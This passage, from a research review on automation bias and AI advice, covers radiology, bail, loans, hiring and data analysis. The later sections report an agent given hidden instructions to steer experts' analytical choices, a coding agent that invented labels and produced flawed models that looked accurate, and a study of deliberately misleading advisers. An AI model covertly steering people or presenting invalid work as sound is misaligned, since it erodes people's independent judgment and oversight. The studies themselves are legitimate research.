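Among the participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably also accepted more wrong suggestions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people had decided how closely to check the AI's suggestions before they saw the first table.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they saw earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. It is hard to demonstrate with AI advice because the advice is usually relevant, so a person who moves towards a good estimate may be learning from it.

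Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure how much the AI influenced their pathology experts, who had judged each image twice. They modelled the second estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first, unaided estimate and the AI's. The expert's first estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's got 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a ten-second countdown and 0.41 without one.

The researchers interpret this as moderate anchoring. But they cite work suggesting that people should move about halfway towards advice that is independent and well intentioned, and by that standard the experts moved slightly too little. The AI's estimate still influenced them when it was poor, though less strongly.

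The AI's weight of 0.44 may also overstate how much the experts used its advice. Even if an expert ignored the AI completely, the model would still give it some weight, because her second estimate and the AI's estimate both track the true percentage. If her errors varied randomly from one reading to the next and were about as large as the AI's, the weights on her first estimate and on the AI's would be roughly equal. A countdown that made her first estimate less reliable would shift even more of the weight to the AI. The experts probably did use the advice, since their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 when they had it.

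A better test of why people defer is to change when they see the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed recommendations more closely if they saw them at the start than if they had already made a provisional judgment. The recommendation contains the same information either way, so information alone can't explain the difference. Either anchoring or a reluctance to abandon an answer they have already given could explain it.

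### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a person who reads the advice carefully can combine it badly with what she already knows. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients and stated the probability of various conditions. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers scored the answers against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

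The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while showing them clinical history did. The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probabilities towards them. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident.

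This shouldn't happen to somebody who combines evidence correctly, because extra information would then help her on average or at worst make no difference. To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a standard model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form, it is

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds from own evidence})$$

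Odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if she had the condition than if she didn't. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and judges the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what they have already seen.

The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*b* was smaller than *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own impression, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

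To see what the second mistake does, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a doctor who has examined a particular patient puts the chance at 30%, and the AI's figure is 80%. The starting odds are 1 to 9. The doctor's 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, so her evidence has multiplied the starting odds by about 3.9. The AI's 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so its evidence has multiplied them by 36. If the two are independent given the patient's true condition, she should apply both multipliers:

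$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3.9 \times 36 \approx 15.4$$

Odds of 15.4 to 1 are a probability of about 94%. But if the AI has used everything the doctor saw, the 80% already includes her evidence. The correct probability is then still 80%, and a doctor who arrives at 94% has counted her evidence twice. She thinks the chance of a false alarm is about 6% when it is 20%.

The two mistakes can cancel out. The table below assumes the AI has used everything the doctor saw, and adds a case in which both give 30%.

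| How the doctor combines the figures | Doctor 30%, AI 80% | Doctor 30%, AI 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 80% | 30% |
| Treats them as independent | 94% | 62% |
| Treats them as independent, with *b* = 0.62 and *d* = 1 | 80% | 50% |

In the first case, underweighting the AI's evidence happens to correct the double counting exactly. In the second, it corrects too little, and two mild suspicions based on the same shadow are combined into an even chance. This fits the finding that the AI's predictions did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues show that if people only underweighted the AI, its advice would always improve their diagnoses. The advice can make diagnoses worse because people also ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

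Other people may not combine evidence in this way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each with one from before the advice and one from after.

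The kind of model that Agarwal and colleagues used implies that people should change their estimates least when they are nearly certain. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 should raise an estimate of 50% to 80%, but an estimate of 5% to only 17%. Kovach and colleagues found instead that people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

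A different rule fitted this behaviour better. People seem to move part of the way from their own belief to the nearest one compatible with the advice. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a person is over 21, and then sees "more likely over 21", moves some distance towards 50%. Someone who already thinks the chance is 70% doesn't change their estimate. The pattern was similar whether or not participants had information about the AI's accuracy.

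These results don't necessarily contradict the radiology findings, since lay people who get a verbal verdict may reason differently from professionals who get a probability. But the results make it risky to assume that double counting explains deference in general. A person who follows the rule that best fitted the photograph data doesn't become more certain when the AI agrees with her.

### The cost of being wrong against advice

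The explanations so far mostly concern what people notice and believe, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that advice can also displace judgment when a person believes exactly what she should. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky option. For a judge, the safe option is to detain a defendant before trial and the risky one is to release him. An algorithm recommends one of the two, and the judge also has private information, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.

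There are two possible mistakes. Detaining somebody who would have caused no trouble has a cost of *c*<sub>I</sub>, and releasing somebody who commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost of *c*<sub>II</sub>. If *p* is the probability of a bad outcome, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of *p* × *c*<sub>II</sub>, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>I</sub>. The judge should therefore release him if

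$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ<sub>II</sub>, which the judge expects to bear if she releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and it goes badly. When the recommendation is to detain, her threshold becomes

$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}$$

Suppose that *c*<sub>I</sub> is 1, *c*<sub>II</sub> is 3 and Δ<sub>II</sub> is 4. The threshold then falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Now consider a judge who has seen the recommendation to detain and, after accounting for any information it provides about the defendant, puts the risk at 20%.

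| | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For society | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Release |
| For the judge | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Detain |

A judge detains a defendant, although she knows that releasing him would be better for society. She estimates the risk correctly and doesn't trust the algorithm more than she should.

A personal penalty for overriding the algorithm can keep a judge from using what she learns in court. Imagine two defendants with the same record, both of whom the algorithm recommends detaining. After hearing them, the judge puts the risk at 20% for one and 40% for the other. She would release the first and detain the second if she faced no penalty, but because of it she detains both, just as she would have if she had followed the recommendation without listening. What she learns in court now changes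 her decision only if it lowers her estimate of the risk to 12.5% or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher personal cost never makes people follow recommendations less, and never makes their decisions better. As the cost grows without limit, people depart from a recommendation only when they are certain. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. This can happen when the personal cost is very high and the algorithm knows much less than the person does. (One remedy they propose is to withhold advice in cases where the algorithm is unsure.)

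Institutions may make it risky for people to override a recommendation. A doctor who harms a patient after ignoring one may find a malpractice claim harder to defend, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every test favored the candidate. There is also some field evidence that recommendations shield judges from blame. Judges probably risk more blame for releasing a defendant than for detaining one, because people notice a crime by a released defendant but can't find out what a detained one would have done.

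Deference could also have a psychological cause. If the judge treats the recommended action as her reference point, she will compare a bad outcome with what would have happened had she followed the advice. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this asymmetry leads to the same behaviour. A judge who felt losses about 2.3 times as strongly as gains would have the threshold of 0.125 in the example, even if nobody else learned what the algorithm had recommended.

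### When deference is reasonable

Some deference is good judgment. In the combination example, a doctor who moves from 30% to 80% because the AI has used all her evidence and more is right to do so. Deference becomes bias when people follow advice further than the information in it justifies. In the judge's case, she is right to let the recommendation change her estimate of the risk, but the change in her threshold is bias because it has nothing to do with the defendant.

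When a radiologist skips a check of the AI's advice, she saves two minutes, but the patient suffers the consequences of any error she misses. Not checking can therefore make sense for the person who decides and still be bad overall.

Records from practice rarely show which kind of deference has occurred. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over the period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

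The attention account predicts this, since the radiologists had both more experience with the system and more work. But they may also have learned that many of the flags they used to reject were right. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, although mortality is a crude measure of how carefully people read scans. It would be more informative to know whether radiologists stopped rejecting only the correct flags, which would be learning, or stopped rejecting the false ones too, which would be deferring too much.

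### Telling the explanations apart

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. For example, more time with the file won't help a judge who defers for fear of blame. Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attention | People look at less of the evidence when advice is present, and miss more when they have a second task |
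| Effort | People catch more errors when checking or objecting becomes easier, with the advice unchanged |
| Anchoring | The same number has more influence if people see it earlier, and even a random number has some |
| Double counting | People become too confident when the AI agrees with them, and less so once they understand that it used the same evidence |
| Cost of being wrong against advice | People state the right probability but make a different decision, and behave differently when nobody can see the recommendation |

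The last test works only if the penalty comes from other people, because private loss aversion would remain when nobody was watching. To detect loss aversion, researchers would need to ask people for a probability as well as a decision.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long to read a case with the AI as without it, which makes it unlikely that they had stopped looking. The radiologists' mistakes also appeared in the probabilities they stated, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation unless it also affected those probabilities. In the photograph experiment, participants had no employer or court to answer to and earned money for accurate beliefs, but they still moved towards the AI's verdict.

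This evidence doesn't rule out blame as a major cause of deference in courts and hospitals, where people face consequences for their mistakes. The radiologists in the experiment were reading old cases, so they faced no risk of being sued.

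## How does advice change what people look at and what they weigh?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent about as long on each case with AI as without it, but reading time doesn't show where they looked. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Average reading time was similar, at 31 seconds with AI and 29 without. But with AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesion instead of 4.4.

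Even before a person accepts or rejects advice, it can change the evidence she uses. It may also affect which cases she opens, what she asks, and how she weighs considerations against each other.

### Marks on an image

The radiologists' narrower search seems to have helped them. Their AUC, the chance that they gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This makes sense if the AI's marks are mostly right, since time spent looking at a tumour is usually more useful than time spent looking at healthy tissue.

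Radiologists risk missing what the AI leaves unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast-screening programme as they read 60 mammograms, which included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it, which are the figures in the AuntMinnie report. Both rates are for the same cancers, so the drop can't be due to the AI missing harder ones.

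The radiologists' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second when they read these cases with the AI and 0.47 times per second without it. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the visual search "contracted", but this rate doesn't show how much of the breast they examined. The rate also fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers caught fell by nearly half. Some radiologists may have looked at the tumour much as before but judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

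The order of the readings is another problem, because everybody read without the AI first and with it six weeks later. In the second round, readers also cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, 39% compared with 21%. If they had become more reluctant to call women back for tests, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Alternatively, they may have found low scores reassuring. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a healthy case shown in AuntMinnie had marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, and two did with it.

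Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports an experiment that varied when radiologists saw an AI's marks. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with its marks visible immediately, and with its marks available on request. On the 102 cases where the AI's score pointed to the right answer, their AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with either version of the AI support. On the 48 where it was misleading, their AUC fell from 0.38 to between 0.21 and 0.23. (An AUC below 0.5 means that they found the healthy cases more suspicious than the cancers, so the cases that misled the AI were evidently hard for people too.) Showing the marks only on request made no significant difference. However, both versions immediately showed the AI's overall rating of the case as low, intermediate or elevated suspicion, so the radiologists did not get an uninfluenced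 first look in either.

Marks on an image can also widen a search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspicious areas. The radiologists found lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but also covered more of the lungs and took more time. The boxes were wrong often enough to give them a reason to keep searching. Three people are too few to show what radiologists generally do.

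Whether the AI's marks help overall depends partly on what share of cancers it finds. If marks raise detection by 8 percentage points for marked cancers and lower it by 32 for unmarked ones, the AI has to mark more than 80% of cancers before radiologists find more with it than without it. Less specialised readers may gain more from each correct mark. Pesapane describes another 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast-imaging specialists.

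### Who makes the shortlist

A tumour that the software fails to mark is still on the screen, but a recruiter may never open the applications at the bottom of a ranking. If software ranks 200 applicants and she reads only the top 20, her judgment has no effect on the other 180, even if she rejects half of those she reads.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations affect a shortlist when people can read every résumé. The 528 American participants had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, two equally qualified candidates were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants therefore had to favour one group unless they picked the unqualified candidate. The researchers excluded trials in which someone did, so the results below don't come from people who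 ignored the résumés altogether.

Participants saw either no recommendations or simulated ones with different amounts of racial bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the estimates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI's advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
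|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to a large extent. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' preference for White candidates fell by about 45 percentage points compared with no AI. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Perhaps they could discount a bias they expected but didn't recognise one they hadn't seen before.

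The 90% figure doesn't measure how many people would pass over a better candidate on an AI's advice, because the qualified candidates were equally good by design and a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The severely biased AI also recommended exactly two people, both from the favoured group, so anyone who accepted both automatically favoured that group. But employers often choose between similar applicants, and if the same biased system breaks every tie, the result is systematic discrimination.

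An employer who rejects AI shortlists still needs another way to choose whom to interview. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. The advantage may be greatest for junior technical jobs, where résumés reveal relatively little. But pass rates cover only people who reached the last stage, so they don't measure how many good applicants each method screened out.

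### Which questions get asked

A doctor gets much of the evidence in a consultation only by asking for it. If a diagnosis appears on the screen after two minutes, she could then ask only about symptoms that fit it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an assistant that listens to the conversation, displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, and suggests questions and physical examinations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. The doctors could see the assistant in 140 randomly selected consultations. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from them.

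Doctors could give up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included a correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The experiment allowed no other diagnostic aids, so the difference might be smaller in an ordinary clinic, where doctors can look things up. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The trial found a possible sign of over-reliance. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. Because doctors often made the same mistake when the suggestion was hidden, most of the 57% agreement would probably have occurred without the AI.

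Doctors agree with an AI whose advice they can't see partly because both rely on the same conversation with the patient. For example, if a doctor never asks a breathless patient about recent long flights, she and the AI both miss a clue that points to a blood clot. The AI is then a weak check on her diagnosis unless it prompts her to ask about travel.

Cusacovich and colleagues didn't measure whether visible suggestions narrowed doctors' questions. Consultations with the assistant lasted 11% longer, which is some evidence against doctors stopping early, although they may have spent the extra time reading the screen. If the AI's suggestions had led doctors to gather much worse information, the AI should have made more mistakes when doctors could see them. Its main suggestion was wrong in 36% of those consultations, compared with 39% when it was hidden. This is a rough test because the two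 groups didn't contain exactly the same cases. Researchers could check more directly by counting the different symptoms doctors asked about in the transcripts.

The assistant appeared to help a lot in the hardest quarter of cases and do slight harm in the easiest quarter. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got a case wrong, with an average of only three unassisted consultations per case. If three doctors missed a diagnosis by chance, the case would be classed as hard, and doctors using the AI would probably do better on it even if the AI had no effect.

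### How much risk counts

A risk score gives people information about one consideration, such as whether a borrower will repay. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a score also makes people give that consideration more weight. Their 2,140 participants were members of the public who worked on either bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans.

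Comparing decisions with and without a score can't show whether the score changes how people weigh risk, because the score also changes how risky a case seems. Asking people to estimate the risk before deciding would make them think about risk even if they saw no score. Green and Chen therefore had some participants make decisions and others estimate the risk in the same cases. They used the average estimate for each case, with or without the score, as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

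In the bail cases, the results fitted these equations, where *r* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points:

$$\text{Without the score: } \log(\text{odds of detention}) = -2.74 + 0.60r$$

$$\text{With the score: } \log(\text{odds of detention}) = -3.88 + 0.87r$$

A 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. For one with a perceived risk of 60%, it raised the chance from about 70% to 79%.

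In the loan cases, the score made participants' risk estimates more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen calculated that this should have reduced rejections from about 22% to 15%. Instead, participants with the score rejected about 23% of applications. When participants estimated the risk at 30%, those with the score rejected 19% of applications, compared with 9% for those without it.

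Information about an applicant can't show how much a default matters compared with a refusal, so if the score had only given people new information, they should have made the same decision at the same perceived risk. A change in that decision implies a change in values, which can be measured with the threshold from the judge example. Without the score, half of participants would reject an applicant with a perceived risk of about 69%, which implies that they considered turning away a good borrower about 2.2 times as bad as making a loan that defaults. With the score, the threshold was about 52%, which implies that they considered the two mistakes almost equally bad. These ratios are rough because few applicants seemed that risky.

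Governments offer such loans partly to help people who can't get affordable ones from banks. A score that makes officials more cautious would weaken that policy without anyone voting to change it. In the bail cases, Green and Chen estimate that the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points, although it lowered detention for both groups. Somebody who thinks people usually give too little weight to risk might welcome the change, but they would need to defend it as a policy choice. The participants didn't seem to notice the change, since those who saw the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk.

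The evidence for this shift depends on decision-makers perceiving the same risk as the people who gave estimates, which may not hold in the loan cases. Participants who had to state a percentage, and earned more for accuracy, had good reason to move towards the score. Those who only had to approve or reject may have paid less attention to it and still thought applicants were fairly risky, in which case rejections would have stayed high without any change in values. The bail result could also occur without people weighing risk differently. If their private estimates vary less when they all see the same score, their decisions will follow the average estimate more closely.

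### What a log leaves out

A hospital or employer that recorded only whether staff accepted or rejected advice would miss many of these effects. A radiologist who misses a cancer the AI didn't mark is logged as agreeing with the AI. A recruiter's overrides include only applicants whose applications she opened, and a doctor's record doesn't list the questions she might have asked without the advice. The scores in Green and Chen's study didn't recommend a decision, so participants had no recommendation to override.

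*The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by the technology executive Tony Bader, proposes that companies also examine what their systems ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default. This would at least identify the 180 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read, but it wouldn't show whom she would have chosen without the ranking.

A randomised comparison can get closer to an answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that varies which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs a reviewer sees, while keeping the reviewer and the application the same. If the decision changes with the input, the algorithm has influenced it. But the method could miss the kind of shift that Green and Chen looked for. If seeing any score makes reviewers care more about what it measures, both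 inputs could have that effect, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

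## Do people notice when a judgment is no longer their own?

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which coin flips decided what an AI agent would recommend to experts. As in the admissions experiment, each choice had two defensible answers, so if the experts' choices followed the coin, the agent must have influenced them. The experts' choices usually followed the coin, and few experts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

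### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions. They expect the agent to write the code and run the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. To test this assumption, the researchers recruited 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

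The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to offer it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the analysts faced.

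| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity after adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

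For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that no participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views.

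### What a coin flip can detect

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That doesn't mean the agent settled 86% of the decisions, because an analyst who ignored it completely would still have matched the coin about half the time. Suppose the agent settled a share *s* of the decisions and made no difference to the rest. Then

$$0.86 = s + \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

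which gives *s* = 0.72. In about 72% of decisions, the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way. (If some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent affected even more decisions than that.)

Researchers can use this method without knowing the correct answer, because a coin flip is unrelated to the data and the analyst's beliefs and can affect her choice only through the agent.

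Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates. The last column gives the chance of a result at least that extreme if the agent's preference had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
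| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and could be due to chance. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had less data on it than on the analytical decisions. The smaller effect is therefore weak evidence that the analysts let the agent settle technical details but kept the important decision for themselves.

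However, the technical details may have settled the important decision. As an invented example, suppose that the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who accepts the agent's argument for the first measure will find a gain above the board's threshold and recommend a rollout. Her recommendation follows honestly from her estimate, and she may ignore whatever the agent says about it, but the coin flip that set the agent's preferred measure has still decided it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% needs confirmation in a larger sample, because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and there were only about three analysts for each.

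### Persuaded or going along?

When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. These figures rest on fewer decisions than the others, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

An analyst who switches may have heard a good argument she hadn't considered, or she may have had no strong view and chosen the easier option. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened, and the main result can't distinguish the two because both produce a choice that matches the coin.

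There is some evidence that analysts went along with the agent without being convinced, and some that it persuaded them. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. The high rate of switching fits persuasion somewhat better, although people also give way to a confident colleague without being convinced. Researchers could test the persuasion explanation by varying the quality of the agent's arguments while keeping its recommendation the same. If weak arguments changed analysts' decisions as often as strong ones, persuasion would be a poor explanation.

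KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Even an analyst who was persuaded by the agent's case hasn't really compared the two options if she heard only that side and would have accepted the opposite case just as readily. But she hasn't made a mistake either, because both options were defensible.

### What the trial leaves open

The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. But it would still have preferences. When the agent wasn't assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. This consistency matters most when many teams use the same model.

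The task also gave analysts less to rely on than usual. They knew the methods but were new to agriculture, the data were synthetic, and the result didn't affect any real farm. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference between novices and experienced analysts.

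Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which protects less against choosing an analysis to suit the results than registering beforehand. It's hard to see how late registration could have produced a 72-point effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the weaker findings.

The agent also seems to have been useful. IT之家 reports that analyses done with the agent took a median of 65 minutes and 6% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 90 minutes and 55% for those done without it. But coin flips decided only the agent's preferences, not who worked with it. The two groups may have differed in skill or effort, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agent. If even half of it did, many employers would gladly accept the loss of independence, because a coding error can make an analysis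 plainly wrong, while one that follows the agent's preferred method is still defensible.

### What people said about their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Yet 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

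The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks, because people who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they got them. An economist who learned a method from a textbook would explain why it suits the data without mentioning the book, but she wouldn't deny having read it if asked.

The 52% is also ambiguous, because the question was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was smallest. Analysts who based the recommendation on their own estimate had some reason to call it theirs. They probably missed how much the agent had shaped that estimate. A more informative test would ask analysts whether each analytical decision was their own and compare their answers with the coin flips.

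People overlook influences from other sources too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of properties and asked estate agents and students to value them. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listing price swayed them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Perhaps experience makes it easier to think of a respectable reason for an estimate, even if that reason didn't produce it.

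People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether advice has helped. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers became more confident when they had access to a chatbot, even though it was wrong half the time.

### Overestimating one's own involvement

The analysts in the Anthropic trial were choosing between acceptable options. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which a coding agent tended to make a serious mistake. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company had 30 minutes to use the agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm. They thought aloud as they worked.

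The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this. The agent usually invented a rule for who counted as having left, then trained a model on the same information the rule used. For instance, it might classify everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then use the number of meetings to predict who leaves. Such a model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but it only reproduces the agent's own rule. Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of those 11 participants noticed it.

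Before the session, participants rated on a five-point scale how involved they are when they work with an agent. Two researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven had claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, by nearly two points on average, and none had claimed less. One of the seven, a senior designer, had described himself as leading the work. He sent the agent two messages during the session, the first with the full instructions and the second asking whether the result met the requirements. His finished work included everything the task asked for, but he couldn't answer any of the questions about how the model worked.

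Ma and colleagues describe the eight experts as either well calibrated or inclined to underestimate their involvement. However, compared with the researchers' ratings, three experts overstated their involvement and five understated it. The average gap between the two sets of ratings was close to zero because these errors cancelled out, which makes the experts look more self-aware as a group than they were individually. None of them matched the researchers' rating exactly, while five of the novices did.

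Part of the gap may come from the question, because participants rated their usual way of working, and an unfamiliar task can change how people work. One data scientist said he normally reads only summaries but would start more manually with a new dataset. Only four of the 20 participants changed their rating after the session. The others may not have noticed how little they did, or they may still have been thinking of their usual work.

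Participants whom the researchers rated as more involved understood their results much better (a correlation of 0.73), though they finished less of the task. Those who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their output (0.68), but graders didn't rate their work more highly. These findings are suggestive at best, because the study had only 20 participants, all from one company.

Some participants noticed that the AI was displacing their own judgment. An expert data scientist remarked that he was "more involved in what the AI has produced now" than in his original thinking. A designer, who distrusted AI more than anyone else in the study, complained that she didn't know how to do the task and felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do it, but had to. She lacked the expertise to check its work, so she could do little about her dependence.

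### Advisers with a hidden aim

The advice discussed so far was honest, even when it was wrong. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Azra Bihorac's commentary for Nonalgorithmic, describes an experiment with dishonest advice. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The 233 participants considered either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

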